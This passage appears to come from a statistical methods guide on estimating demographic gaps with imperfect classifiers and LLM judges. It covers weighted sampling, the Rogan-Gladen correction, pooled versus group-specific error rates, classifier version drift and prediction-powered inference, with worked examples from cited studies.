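Weighting each labelled text by the number of texts it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection, solves this problem. A flagged text about A counts 1,250/200 = 6.25 times, and an unflagged one counts 8,750/200 = 43.75 times. For B, the weights are 4 and 46. With these weights, the four counts again give a specificity of about 95% and a sensitivity of about 80% for both groups. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that the researcher sets the selection probabilities and so knows the weights exactly, unlike in most studies with missing data.

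With the weights, the enriched sample estimates the false positive rate much more precisely than a random sample of the same size. For group A, the standard error falls from about 1.1 points to 0.5. But the standard error for sensitivity rises from about 6 points to 7, because the sample contains fewer unflagged texts where misses can be found, and each miss has a weight of 43.75.

*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a few misses have the same effect. A program searches 1,100 medical records for a disease and flags 100. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records and find 49 true positives, 1 false positive, 3 false negatives and 47 true negatives. The raw sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%. After weighting, the three misses represent 60 patients and the sensitivity falls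 to 62%. If the reviewers had found two misses instead of three, the weighted sensitivity would have been 71%.

Bhasin and colleagues report an interval of 55% to 68% for the weighted sensitivity, which is much too narrow. According to their own interval for the unflagged records, between 2% and 16% of those patients had the disease, and that range alone allows a sensitivity from 38% to 82%. To measure sensitivity better, a researcher has to look harder for misses, for example by labelling extra texts that scored just below the cut-off or that a second classifier flagged, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling.

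Weighting cannot correct error rates measured on a sample of handpicked clear cases, such as glaring insults and obviously harmless sentences. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* found that medical studies overstated accuracy the most when they used a case-control design, which typically compares known patients with people known to be healthy. About a fifth of the studies it examined used this design.

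Researchers can also label more texts where the classifier is less reliable, but the savings are usually small. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human ratings well in one half of the data (a squared correlation of 0.8) and poorly in the other half (0.3). The best design is to label 33 texts from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, a uniform sample needs about 101 labels for the same precision.

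### Crayton's check of six prompt conditions

Crayton's October 2026 study compares different kinds of sample on one task. Its groups are prompt conditions rather than demographic groups, and LLMs rather than people assigned its reference labels, so its figures measure disagreement between automatic labellers. It still shows how much a check of this size can establish about a difference between groups.

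Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. One follow-up prompt only asked the model to reconsider its answer, while others pressed it harder. The classifier checked responses for unsupported claims about the invented subject, using fixed rules and an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for ambiguous responses. Mistral Large 3 supplied the reference labels, and MiniMax M3 labelled many of the same responses as a second rater.

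To find failures, Crayton drew a deliberately hard sample of 550 responses, with extra ones from the high-pressure prompts and from the ambiguous cases that went to the judge. *Precision*, the share of flagged texts that really have the property, was 68% in this sample. It was 87% in a balanced sample of 288 responses, with 48 per condition and 8 per model within each condition. For the neutral prompt alone, precision was 67% in the hard sample and 96% in the balanced one.

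Precision depends on the mix of texts in the sample. If $\pi$ is the share of sampled texts that have the property,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{Se}\cdot\pi}{\text{Se}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

In the equal-error example, precision is 64% for group A and 40% for group B, but it would be 94% in a sample where half of the texts were harmful. A hard sample changes $\pi$ and usually worsens the error rates too, because borderline texts are harder to label. It can also distort the difference between groups. According to the reference labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 25 points higher under the Authority prompt than under the Existence prompt in the balanced sample, but 5 points lower in the hard sample.

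The balanced sample gave these counts:

| Condition | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | False positive rate | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
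| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

The classifier's false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions, but its pooled F1 score, a common summary that combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916. Most researchers would accept a classifier with that score without checking further.

Even so, Crayton's test did not reject the hypothesis that all six false positive rates were equal (p = 0.11). The largest difference between two conditions had a p-value of about 0.01 before correction for the 15 pairwise comparisons, but was not significant afterwards (p = 0.16). The 33.3% comes from 7 errors in 21 responses, so the sample is too small to show either that the rates differ or that they are equal. Crayton calculated that each condition needs about 20 responses without the property to detect a gap as large as the biggest one observed, and 292 to detect a difference between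 rates of 20% and 30%.

A different task in the same study provides stronger evidence of unequal errors. On 900 conversation turns, another automatic judge caught 35.5% of the 183 positive cases under a neutral prompt and 69.1% of the 246 positive cases under a prompt that asserted something false. Many turns came from the same conversations, so they aren't independent.

A researcher can also check the difference between prompts directly, without estimating error rates. Crayton took 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question, and had both LLM raters label the responses to four follow-up prompts. By the classifier's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt, but by the main rater's labels the increase was 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8). The classifier had overstated the difference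 by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

The main rater's labels gave more support to two other comparisons. Also insisting in the prompt that the invented thing existed raised the rate by 11.3 points according to the classifier and 7.0 according to the main rater. The third difference hardly changed, from −16.3 points with the classifier's labels to −16.7 with the main rater's.

Crayton also tried correcting the 11.3-point difference with the sensitivities and specificities from the balanced sample. The corrected difference was 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). With only 48 labelled responses per condition, the error rates were too uncertain for the correction to be useful. The matched check gave a much clearer result but required 2,400 ratings.

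The result also depends on the raters. Changing 7 of the 600 reference labels in the first comparison would erase the 2.3-point difference. Erasing the 7.0-point difference would take 21 changes, and the 16.7-point difference would take 50. The two LLM raters disagreed on 4.75% of the responses, or about 28 in 600, which would be enough to erase either of the two smaller differences if every disagreement were an error favouring the same condition. The disagreements evidently weren't that one-sided, because the second rater's labels gave differences of 2.3 and 10.7 points.

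### When the reference labels are wrong

People also disagree about harm. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023) had three annotators label the regard in 285 generated texts about groups in New Zealand, and all three agreed on only 96. Dropping the disputed texts would leave mostly easy ones, on which a classifier makes fewer errors. Even their agreement is limited evidence, because all three annotators were men aged 20 to 40 with postgraduate degrees, and only one was Māori.

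Random mistakes by raters make a classifier look worse than it is, especially when the property is rare. Suppose a classifier is perfect, but a rater misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly labels 2% of harmless texts harmful. If 4% of the texts about one group are harmful, the rater labels 5.5% of that group's texts harmful, and more than a third of those labels are wrong. The classifier correctly leaves the mislabelled texts unflagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 65%. If 10% of the texts about another group are harmful, its sensitivity for that group appears to be 83%. The classifier therefore seems to miss more of the harm in texts about the first group, even though the rater's error rates were the same for both.

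If the raters err independently, taking the majority label of three such raters would raise the apparent sensitivity at the 4% rate from 65% to 97%. Extra raters therefore help most when harm is rare.

Labelling a sample doesn't correct for mistakes that all the raters share. If the raters and the classifier both wrongly label the same 5% of harmless texts about a group as harmful, comparing their labels will show no false positives. This could happen if the classifier learned from people with the same prejudices as the raters. The raters' labels can also distort the gap between groups, just as a classifier's labels can. If raters wrongly label 3% of harmless texts about group A and 1% of those about group B as harmful, and make no other mistakes, the gap calculated from their labels will be nearly 2 percentage points too high.

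LLM raters are especially likely to share mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had LLM judges vote several times on which of two replies was better. Errors in repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. An LLM that supplies reference labels to check another LLM's verdicts may therefore miss many of the errors.

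A researcher can recompute each group's error rates using one rater's labels at a time. If the difference between groups has the same direction with every rater, ordinary disagreement among raters doesn't explain it. If the direction changes with the rater, for example between raters who belong to the group and raters who don't, labelling more texts won't resolve the disagreement. The researcher then has to decide whose judgment the definition should follow, or report both results.

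### When a new check is needed

Crayton calls for a new check whenever the prompts, definition, classifier, language models, sampling or raters change. This is strict but reasonable, because a new language model or prompt set produces different texts, which may change the classifier's average error rates even if the classifier stays the same.

A classifier can also change without notice. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They report that Jigsaw retrained it without giving researchers fixed versions or a list of changes. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation. If a language model writes longer texts about one group, Perspective will leave more of the writing about that group unscored.

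Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of such updates by rescoring old texts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic when the dataset came out in 2020, but only 11,676 did in February 2023. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then less than six months old. The toxicity rates of 13 models changed, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd although its texts had not changed.

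Updating the classifier during a bias study can change the measured gap even if each version has the same error rates for both groups. In the equal-error example, suppose a researcher scores the texts about group A before an update raises the specificity from 0.95 to 0.97, and the texts about group B after it. The measured rates are 12.5% and 6.1%, a gap of 6.4 points. Using either version for both groups would have given a gap of 4.5 or 4.6 points. Researchers should score all groups together and record the date.

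Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to measure its errors on new texts or check old scores. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, according to Perspective API's notice. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will help with comparisons to older work, but they can't show how Perspective would have labelled a new model's output. Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with public weights and a fixed version. Some alternatives have similar problems to Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service runs under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. Detoxify can run in a fixed version, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

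Replacing an LLM judge with a newer, supposedly better one also requires a new check. Yang and colleagues compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. On the three datasets with paired replies, successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and no difference was significant. On one dataset, 14.7% of the verdicts from the newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two replies.

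Most of these tasks asked which of two replies was better, so they don't show how replacing a judge changes a demographic gap. Even judges with similar accuracy could produce different gaps. Two judges that each label 85% of texts correctly can disagree on up to 30% of them, and their mistakes may affect different groups.

When only the classifier changes, a researcher who has kept the labelled texts can run the new classifier on them to get its four counts for each group. This requires no new labelling, as long as nobody used those texts to tune the new classifier. An enriched sample keeps its original weights because they depend on how the researcher drew the texts, not on the new classifier's flags.

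Rescoring the labelled texts can also reveal unannounced changes to the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the older results need rescoring too. For an LLM judge, the researcher first has to know how much its labels vary between identical runs. Rescoring old texts can't detect a change in the language model's output, so a new model or prompt set requires a new human-labelled sample.

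## Correcting each group's rate from the classifier's error rates

A researcher can calculate a group's true rate from its measured rate and the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate for that group, which come from a labelled sample. The result is only as accurate as those error rates. Using the same error rates for both groups can leave the corrected gap further from the true gap than the uncorrected one.

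### Solving for the true rate

A group's measured rate is $m = \text{FPR} + J\,p$. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

Subtracting the false positive rate removes the flags that the classifier would produce even if no text were harmful. This leaves the true rate multiplied by J, so dividing by J recovers the true rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend applying it within each group and then taking the difference between the results.

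In the earlier case where classifier errors widened the gap, the measured rates are 17% for group A and 8% for group B. The sensitivity is 0.80 for both groups, and the specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B. The corrected rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10% for A and (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 4% for B. Both match the true rates, so the gap falls from 9 points to the true 6.

With more than two labels, such as negative, neutral and positive regard, a matrix replaces the two error rates. Let $C_{ab}$ be the share of texts with reference label $b$ to which the classifier gives label $a$. If $\mathbf{m}$ lists the measured shares and $\mathbf{p}$ the true ones, then

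$$\mathbf{m} = C\,\mathbf{p}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{p}} = C^{-1}\mathbf{m}.$$

The correction requires six separate error rates per group when there are three labels, and 30 when there are six. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-point scale, and used 200 labelled items to estimate its error rates. Of 1,000 items, 250 belonged in the "weak accept" category. The judge put 312 there on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. In the "weak reject" category, the true count was 300, and the correction overshot it by reducing the judge's average from 322 to 280. The correction also raised the standard errors for these two categories from about 3 items to 12.

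Merging neutral and positive texts into one category reduces the labelling, but it can give the groups different false positive rates. The classifier may mistake neutral texts for negative more often than it mistakes positive ones. If so, the group with the higher proportion of neutral texts in the merged category has a higher false positive rate, even if the classifier's error rate for each kind of text is the same in both groups.

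### The correction on generated faces

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested an algebraically identical correction, called CLEAM, on image generators. They measured representation instead of harm, so their classifier labelled the gender of each generated face. To find the true share of each gender, they had crowd workers label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators.

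Of the faces generated by StyleGAN2, 64.2% were female. A classifier with about 97% accuracy measured 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. It labelled 94.7% of female faces and 1.7% of male faces as female, so the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 63.8%, which reduces the relative error to 0.62%. For a classifier with 86% accuracy, the correction raised the measured share from 53.2% to 63.6%.

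Teo and colleagues estimated the classifiers' error rates on real photographs. The correction worked because those rates were close to the rates on generated faces. A researcher can't assume the rates will be that close for text.

They also point out that earlier papers had claimed fairness gains smaller than this measurement error. The reported relative improvement for one method was 2.35%, measured with the same classifier code, and the further gains reported for two later methods were 0.32% and 0.75%. This is a good reason to doubt the gains, but it doesn't disprove them. If the classifier had the same error rates on both generators' images, its errors would have shrunk a real difference between the generators by about 7% and couldn't have created one. Determining whether the gains are real would require the classifier's error rates for each generator.

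CLEAM's intervals are less convincing than its point estimates, because CLEAM computes them as if the classifier's error rates were known exactly. The paper reports 16 corrected 95% intervals for the two face generators, averaged over repeated runs, and five of them exclude the share that the crowd workers found.

### Why shared error rates can make the gap worse

Estimating error rates separately for two groups takes twice as many labels, so pooling the groups' labelled texts seems like a sensible way to reduce labelling. In the running example, the pooled specificity is about 0.925 and J is 0.725.

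| Error rates used | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (measured rates) | 17.0% | 8.0% | 9.0 |
| Each group's own | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Pooled across groups | 13.1% | 0.7% | 12.4 |
| Group B's for both | 16.0% | 4.0% | 12.0 |

The pooled correction doubles the error in the gap, from 3 points to 6.4. When both groups share the same error rates, the false positive rate drops out of the difference:

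$$\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B = \frac{m_A - m_B}{J}.$$

A shared correction therefore only divides the measured gap by J. Because J is below 1 for an imperfect classifier, this always enlarges the gap and never changes its sign. The correction can help only if the measured gap has the right sign and is too small, as happens when both groups have the same error rates. In the earlier case where unequal error rates produced a 4.8-point gap although the true gap was zero, the shared correction increases it to 6.6 points. In the case where they reversed the gap to −5.1 points, the correction gives −7.3.

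Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results from applying B's error rates to A. In the notation used here, the corrected gap differs from the true gap by

$$\frac{(\text{Se}_A - \text{Se}_B)\,p_A + (\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B)(1 - p_A)}{J_B}.$$

The numerator is the part of the measured gap that Li attributes to unequal errors. The correction restores the true gap to its full size, but it also magnifies this part. In the example, the false gap grows from 4.5 points to 6.

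Sharing only the sensitivity between groups distorts the gap much less when harm is rare. Suppose the true sensitivities are 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B, and the researcher uses 0.80 for both but keeps the separate false positive rates. The corrected rates are 10.7% and 3.7%, so the gap is 7.0 percentage points instead of 6. This can be a reasonable compromise when a group's labelled sample contains only two or three harmful texts. The researcher should still report how the gap changes if the sensitivities differ.

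### A confident answer with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested shared corrections on two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. An LLM judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether they had reached the correct answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to compare the models. The shared correction applied the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

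The following differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | True | Measured | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) |

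In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, which made Gemma look worse, and dividing the gap by Qwen's J of 0.38 nearly tripled it. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval spans more than 100 points because J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. The pattern was the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, for which the shared estimate was −21.8 points.

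The mathematics result is more worrying for anyone who plans to test for unequal errors and pool if the test finds none. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction produced a significant gap between two models that were practically tied.

In law, the measured difference was almost exactly right because the judge had overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points and the errors cancelled. Both corrections gave worse estimates, though their intervals were wide enough to include the true difference.

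In Fiedler's simulations, the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, and the true difference between the models is 5 points. In one series, J is 0.3 for one model and higher for the other by varying amounts. When the difference in J reaches 0.3, the shared correction has a larger bias than the uncorrected rates, and its intervals contain the true difference less often. In another series, the difference in J stays at 0.05 while J itself falls. Even this small difference makes the intervals miss the true difference too often, and they miss it more often as J falls.

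These comparisons are between models, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the errors when comparing demographic groups, but the same algebra applies because it works for any two sets of texts.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J. Equal J does not ensure that the gap between groups is measured correctly. Suppose the sensitivity and false positive rate are 0.80 and 0.10 for group A, and 0.75 and 0.05 for group B, so J is 0.70 for both. If 4% of the texts about each group are harmful, the true gap is zero, but the measured gap is 5 points, and applying the same correction to both groups raises it to 7.1. A researcher therefore has to compare sensitivity and the false positive rate separately between groups.

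### How precise a corrected rate is

Separate error rates remove the bias, but estimating them adds uncertainty. Let $n$ be the number of texts that only the classifier has labelled, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the numbers of harmful and harmless texts in the group's labelled sample. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat{p})^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{r_0} + \frac{\hat{p}^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{r_1}\right].$$

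The terms in brackets come from sampling the scored texts and from estimating the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Only the first shrinks when the researcher scores more texts. With 50,000 scored texts and 500 randomly chosen labelled texts per group, the standard errors in the running example are 2.0 points for group A and 1.4 for group B. The corrected gap is 6.0 points, plus or minus 4.8, and more than 98% of its variance comes from the labelled samples.

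Dividing by J² increases the variance more when the classifier is weaker. It multiplies the variance by 1.8 when J is 0.75, by 4 when J is 0.5 and by 11 when J is 0.3. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which applies the same correction in drug discovery, warns that a weak classifier can leave an interval too wide to be informative.

For an interval around one group's rate, Lee and colleagues adjust the counts first, because the plain formula is unreliable in small samples. For a 95% interval:

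1. Add one correct and one incorrect classifier label to the harmful labelled texts, and do the same for the harmless ones.
2. Add about 1.9 flagged and 1.9 unflagged texts to the scored texts.
3. Recompute the corrected rate and its variance from these counts, with the enlarged totals in place of $n$, $r_0$ and $r_1$.
4. Add a small shift to the corrected rate, equal to $7.7\left[\hat{p}\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})/r_1 - (1-\hat{p})\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/r_0\right]$.
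5. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

In the running example, this gives intervals of 6.0% to 14.1% for group A and 1.2% to 6.9% for group B. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 labelled items, the corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the measured rate almost never did, except near the few true rates where the judge's errors cancel out. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which would be too wide to detect a gap of a few points.

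A study that only tests whether a rate is below a limit can avoid the division. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the measured rate it would produce and tests against that. If the limit for group A is 15%, the corresponding measured rate is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 20.5%. With the same labelled sample, a measured rate below about 18.1% shows at the 5% level that the true rate is under the limit, so A's 17% passes. The uncertainty in the error rates still matters. In the paper's comparisons with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method performed worse than a test that used the exact error rates.

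### How many harmful and harmless texts to label

A researcher who can influence the mix of the labelled sample should label more texts of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' rule for a fixed total, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both near 1, is

$$\frac{r_0}{r_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}}}.$$

A pilot sample of, for example, ten harmless and ten harmful texts provides estimates of the error rates, which the rule then uses to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. For group A, the rule gives about 3.5 harmless texts per harmful one, or 388 and 112 out of 500. The resulting standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for an equal split.

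A random sample of 500, with about 450 harmless texts and 50 harmful ones, does just as well. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of 6.75, which differs from the rule's ratio because the rule uses the measured rate, inflated by false positives, instead of the true one. When harm is rare, a random sample is therefore hard to improve on. The pilot also requires about 250 random labels to find ten harmful texts if 4% of the texts are harmful. Searching among flagged texts is faster, but it overstates the sensitivity unless the researcher weights the labels.

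### When the human labels alone are better

The same human labels can also estimate the true rate directly, as the share of labelled texts that are harmful. In the running example, the gap estimated this way has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for the corrected gap. The corrected gap would need about 2.3 times as many human labels to be as precise, even though it also uses 100,000 classifier labels.

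Lee and colleagues work out when the correction wins. With unlimited classifier labels and a large, random labelled sample, the corrected rate has the lower variance if

$$p(1-p) > \frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + p\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{J^2}.$$

The condition is easiest to meet at a true rate of 50%, but even then, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed 85%. The condition is much stricter when harmful texts are rare. With a sensitivity of 80%, the false positive rate has to be below about 4.1% if 10% of the texts are harmful, below 1.8% if 4% are, and below 0.24% if 0.5% are. Few toxicity models are likely to have a false positive rate below 0.24%.

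None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen when the labelled texts are a random sample of the scored ones.

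Correcting a rate can make it less accurate, even when the correction removes a real bias. Fiedler cites earlier work in veterinary epidemiology which found that a corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than an uncorrected one. In the equal-error example, with a specificity of 0.95 for both groups, the uncorrected gap is 1.5 points too small. Correcting it with 500 labels per group removes that bias but gives the gap a standard error of 2.0 points, so the uncorrected gap would typically be closer to the truth. Its ordinary confidence interval would still be wrong, however, and a researcher can't know in advance that the bias is so small.

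### Reusing old error rates

Unlike an average of human labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction can use a labelled sample whose true rate of harmful texts differs from that of the scored texts. Sensitivity depends only on how the classifier handles harmful texts, and the false positive rate only on how it handles harmless ones, so changing the proportion of harmful texts doesn't change either rate.

Suppose a developer retrains the language model and group A's true rate falls from 10% to 4%. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the measured rate falls to 12.8%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives (0.128 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 4%. The rate estimated from the old human labels would still be 10%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the scored texts and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased,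 while the other corrections they tested became biased whenever the two rates differed.

Correcting with the old error rates gives wrong results if the new texts are easier or harder to classify. Suppose A's true rate stays at 10%, but the retrained model writes fewer borderline texts and the false positive rate drops from 10% to 7%. The measured rate is then 14.3%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 6.1%. A developer would wrongly conclude that A's rate had improved by nearly 4 points.

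At A's error rates, an error of one percentage point in the estimated false positive rate moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by 0.14. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern for a related estimator when failures are rare, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. A researcher who can check only a few new texts should therefore check mainly harmless ones, which a random sample provides anyway.

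Lee and colleagues note that a judge's error rates could vary with length, style and prompt type. They suggest, for example, estimating error rates separately for short and long texts, correcting the rate in each subset and then combining the results. This protects against a change in the mix of lengths, but each subset needs enough labels. Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates estimated from a conveniently available set of texts give the wrong correction if the classifier errs more on the texts weighted most heavily in the final rate. They recommend sampling and weighting the labelled texts in the same way as the scored ones.

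### Rates below zero

A classifier's measured rate must lie between its false positive rate and its sensitivity, because those are the rates it would produce if none or all of the texts were harmful, respectively. The corrected rate is negative if the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate, and exceeds 100% if the measured rate is above the estimated sensitivity.

A negative corrected rate can be a sign that the error rates were measured on the wrong texts. For example, applying the error rates from Dhamala and colleagues' crowd-worker check to their whole study gives a toxicity rate of about −19%, which is too far below zero to be due to chance.

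Smaller negative values can easily arise by chance. Edwards and colleagues correct the HIV rate among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. They took the test's specificity from another study, in which 1 of 32 women without HIV tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If none of the 32 women had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%. If two had, it would have been −1.0%, which is impossible.

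Corrected rates can also be negative in bias studies. If 0.5% of the texts about a group are harmful and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%, more than a third of random samples of 500 labelled texts would give a negative corrected rate.

Researchers often replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from scientific reviews were similar, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate falls below 3.2%. That threshold comes from 3 false positives in 94 pairs, so the real false positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. Replacing negative rates with zero also biases the gap between groups. In the example with a true rate of 0.5%, it raises the group's average corrected rate to about 0.8%, which shrinks the gap between that group and any group with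 a higher rate. Researchers should leave negative values in when they subtract one group's rate from another's.

Shen and colleagues avoid impossible values by estimating the true rate and both error rates together. They choose the values that make the human and classifier labels most probable, while keeping the true rate between 0 and 1 and each error rate within a plausible range based on the labelled sample. On outputs from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, this method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated share of unsafe replies by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of classifier confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Limiting the rates to these ranges introduces a small bias, and an estimate of exactly zero still mainly reflects a lack of information.

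No correction can recover harm that the classifier never flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. An automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the measured rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise.

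The missed defects are poor evidence about LLM judges, because the check didn't use the judge's quality scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check failed none of them. The check's sensitivity to these defects, and therefore its J, was close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if the check caught about a fifth of the defects, a measured rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending mostly on whether the specificity is 0.95 or 1. They stress that nobody had measured the specificity, and that their figure for sensitivity counts recurring types of defect rather than individual conversations. They conclude that a check with no flags can't put any upper limit on the true rate, which is too strong if the sensitivity is known.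 With a sensitivity of 20% for defective conversations, no flags in 100 would put the true rate below about 15%. But if the sensitivity could be zero, only the human review gives any information about the defects.

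## Correcting the gap with hand-labelled texts directly

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates. But the share of a group's labelled texts that people marked as harmful is itself an estimate of the group's true rate. Methods that also use this share give a more precise estimate of the gap, provided that people have labelled a random sample of each group's texts.

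### Prediction-powered inference for one group

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts with the classifier's rate on all of a group's texts and adds the average difference between the reference label and the classifier label in the labelled sample:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}} = m + (\bar{y} - \bar{w}).$$

Here $m$ is the measured rate, $\bar{y}$ is the share of labelled texts that the raters call harmful, and $\bar{w}$ is the share of the same texts that the classifier flags.

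In the running example, group A has a true rate of 10%, but a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 gives a measured rate of 17%. Suppose the raters call 56 of 500 labelled texts harmful (11.2%) and the classifier flags 90 of the same texts (18.0%). The raters' rate is 6.8 points lower, so the PPI estimate is 17.0 − 6.8 = 10.2%.

The bracket estimates the group's signed error with its sign reversed, so PPI removes the error in the gap identity without estimating sensitivity or specificity. This works even if the classifier errs more on long texts or on certain prompts, because a random sample contains those texts in the right proportions.

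Unfortunately, the result can be less precise than the human labels alone. The share that the raters call harmful has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 / 500} = 1.34 \text{ points}.$$

With an effectively unlimited number of scored texts, $m$ has no sampling error, and only the differences between the two labels add uncertainty. The labels differ on 11% of texts (9% false positives and 2% misses), and the average difference is 7 points, so PPI's standard error is

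$$\sqrt{(0.11 - 0.07^2)/500} = 1.45 \text{ points}.$$

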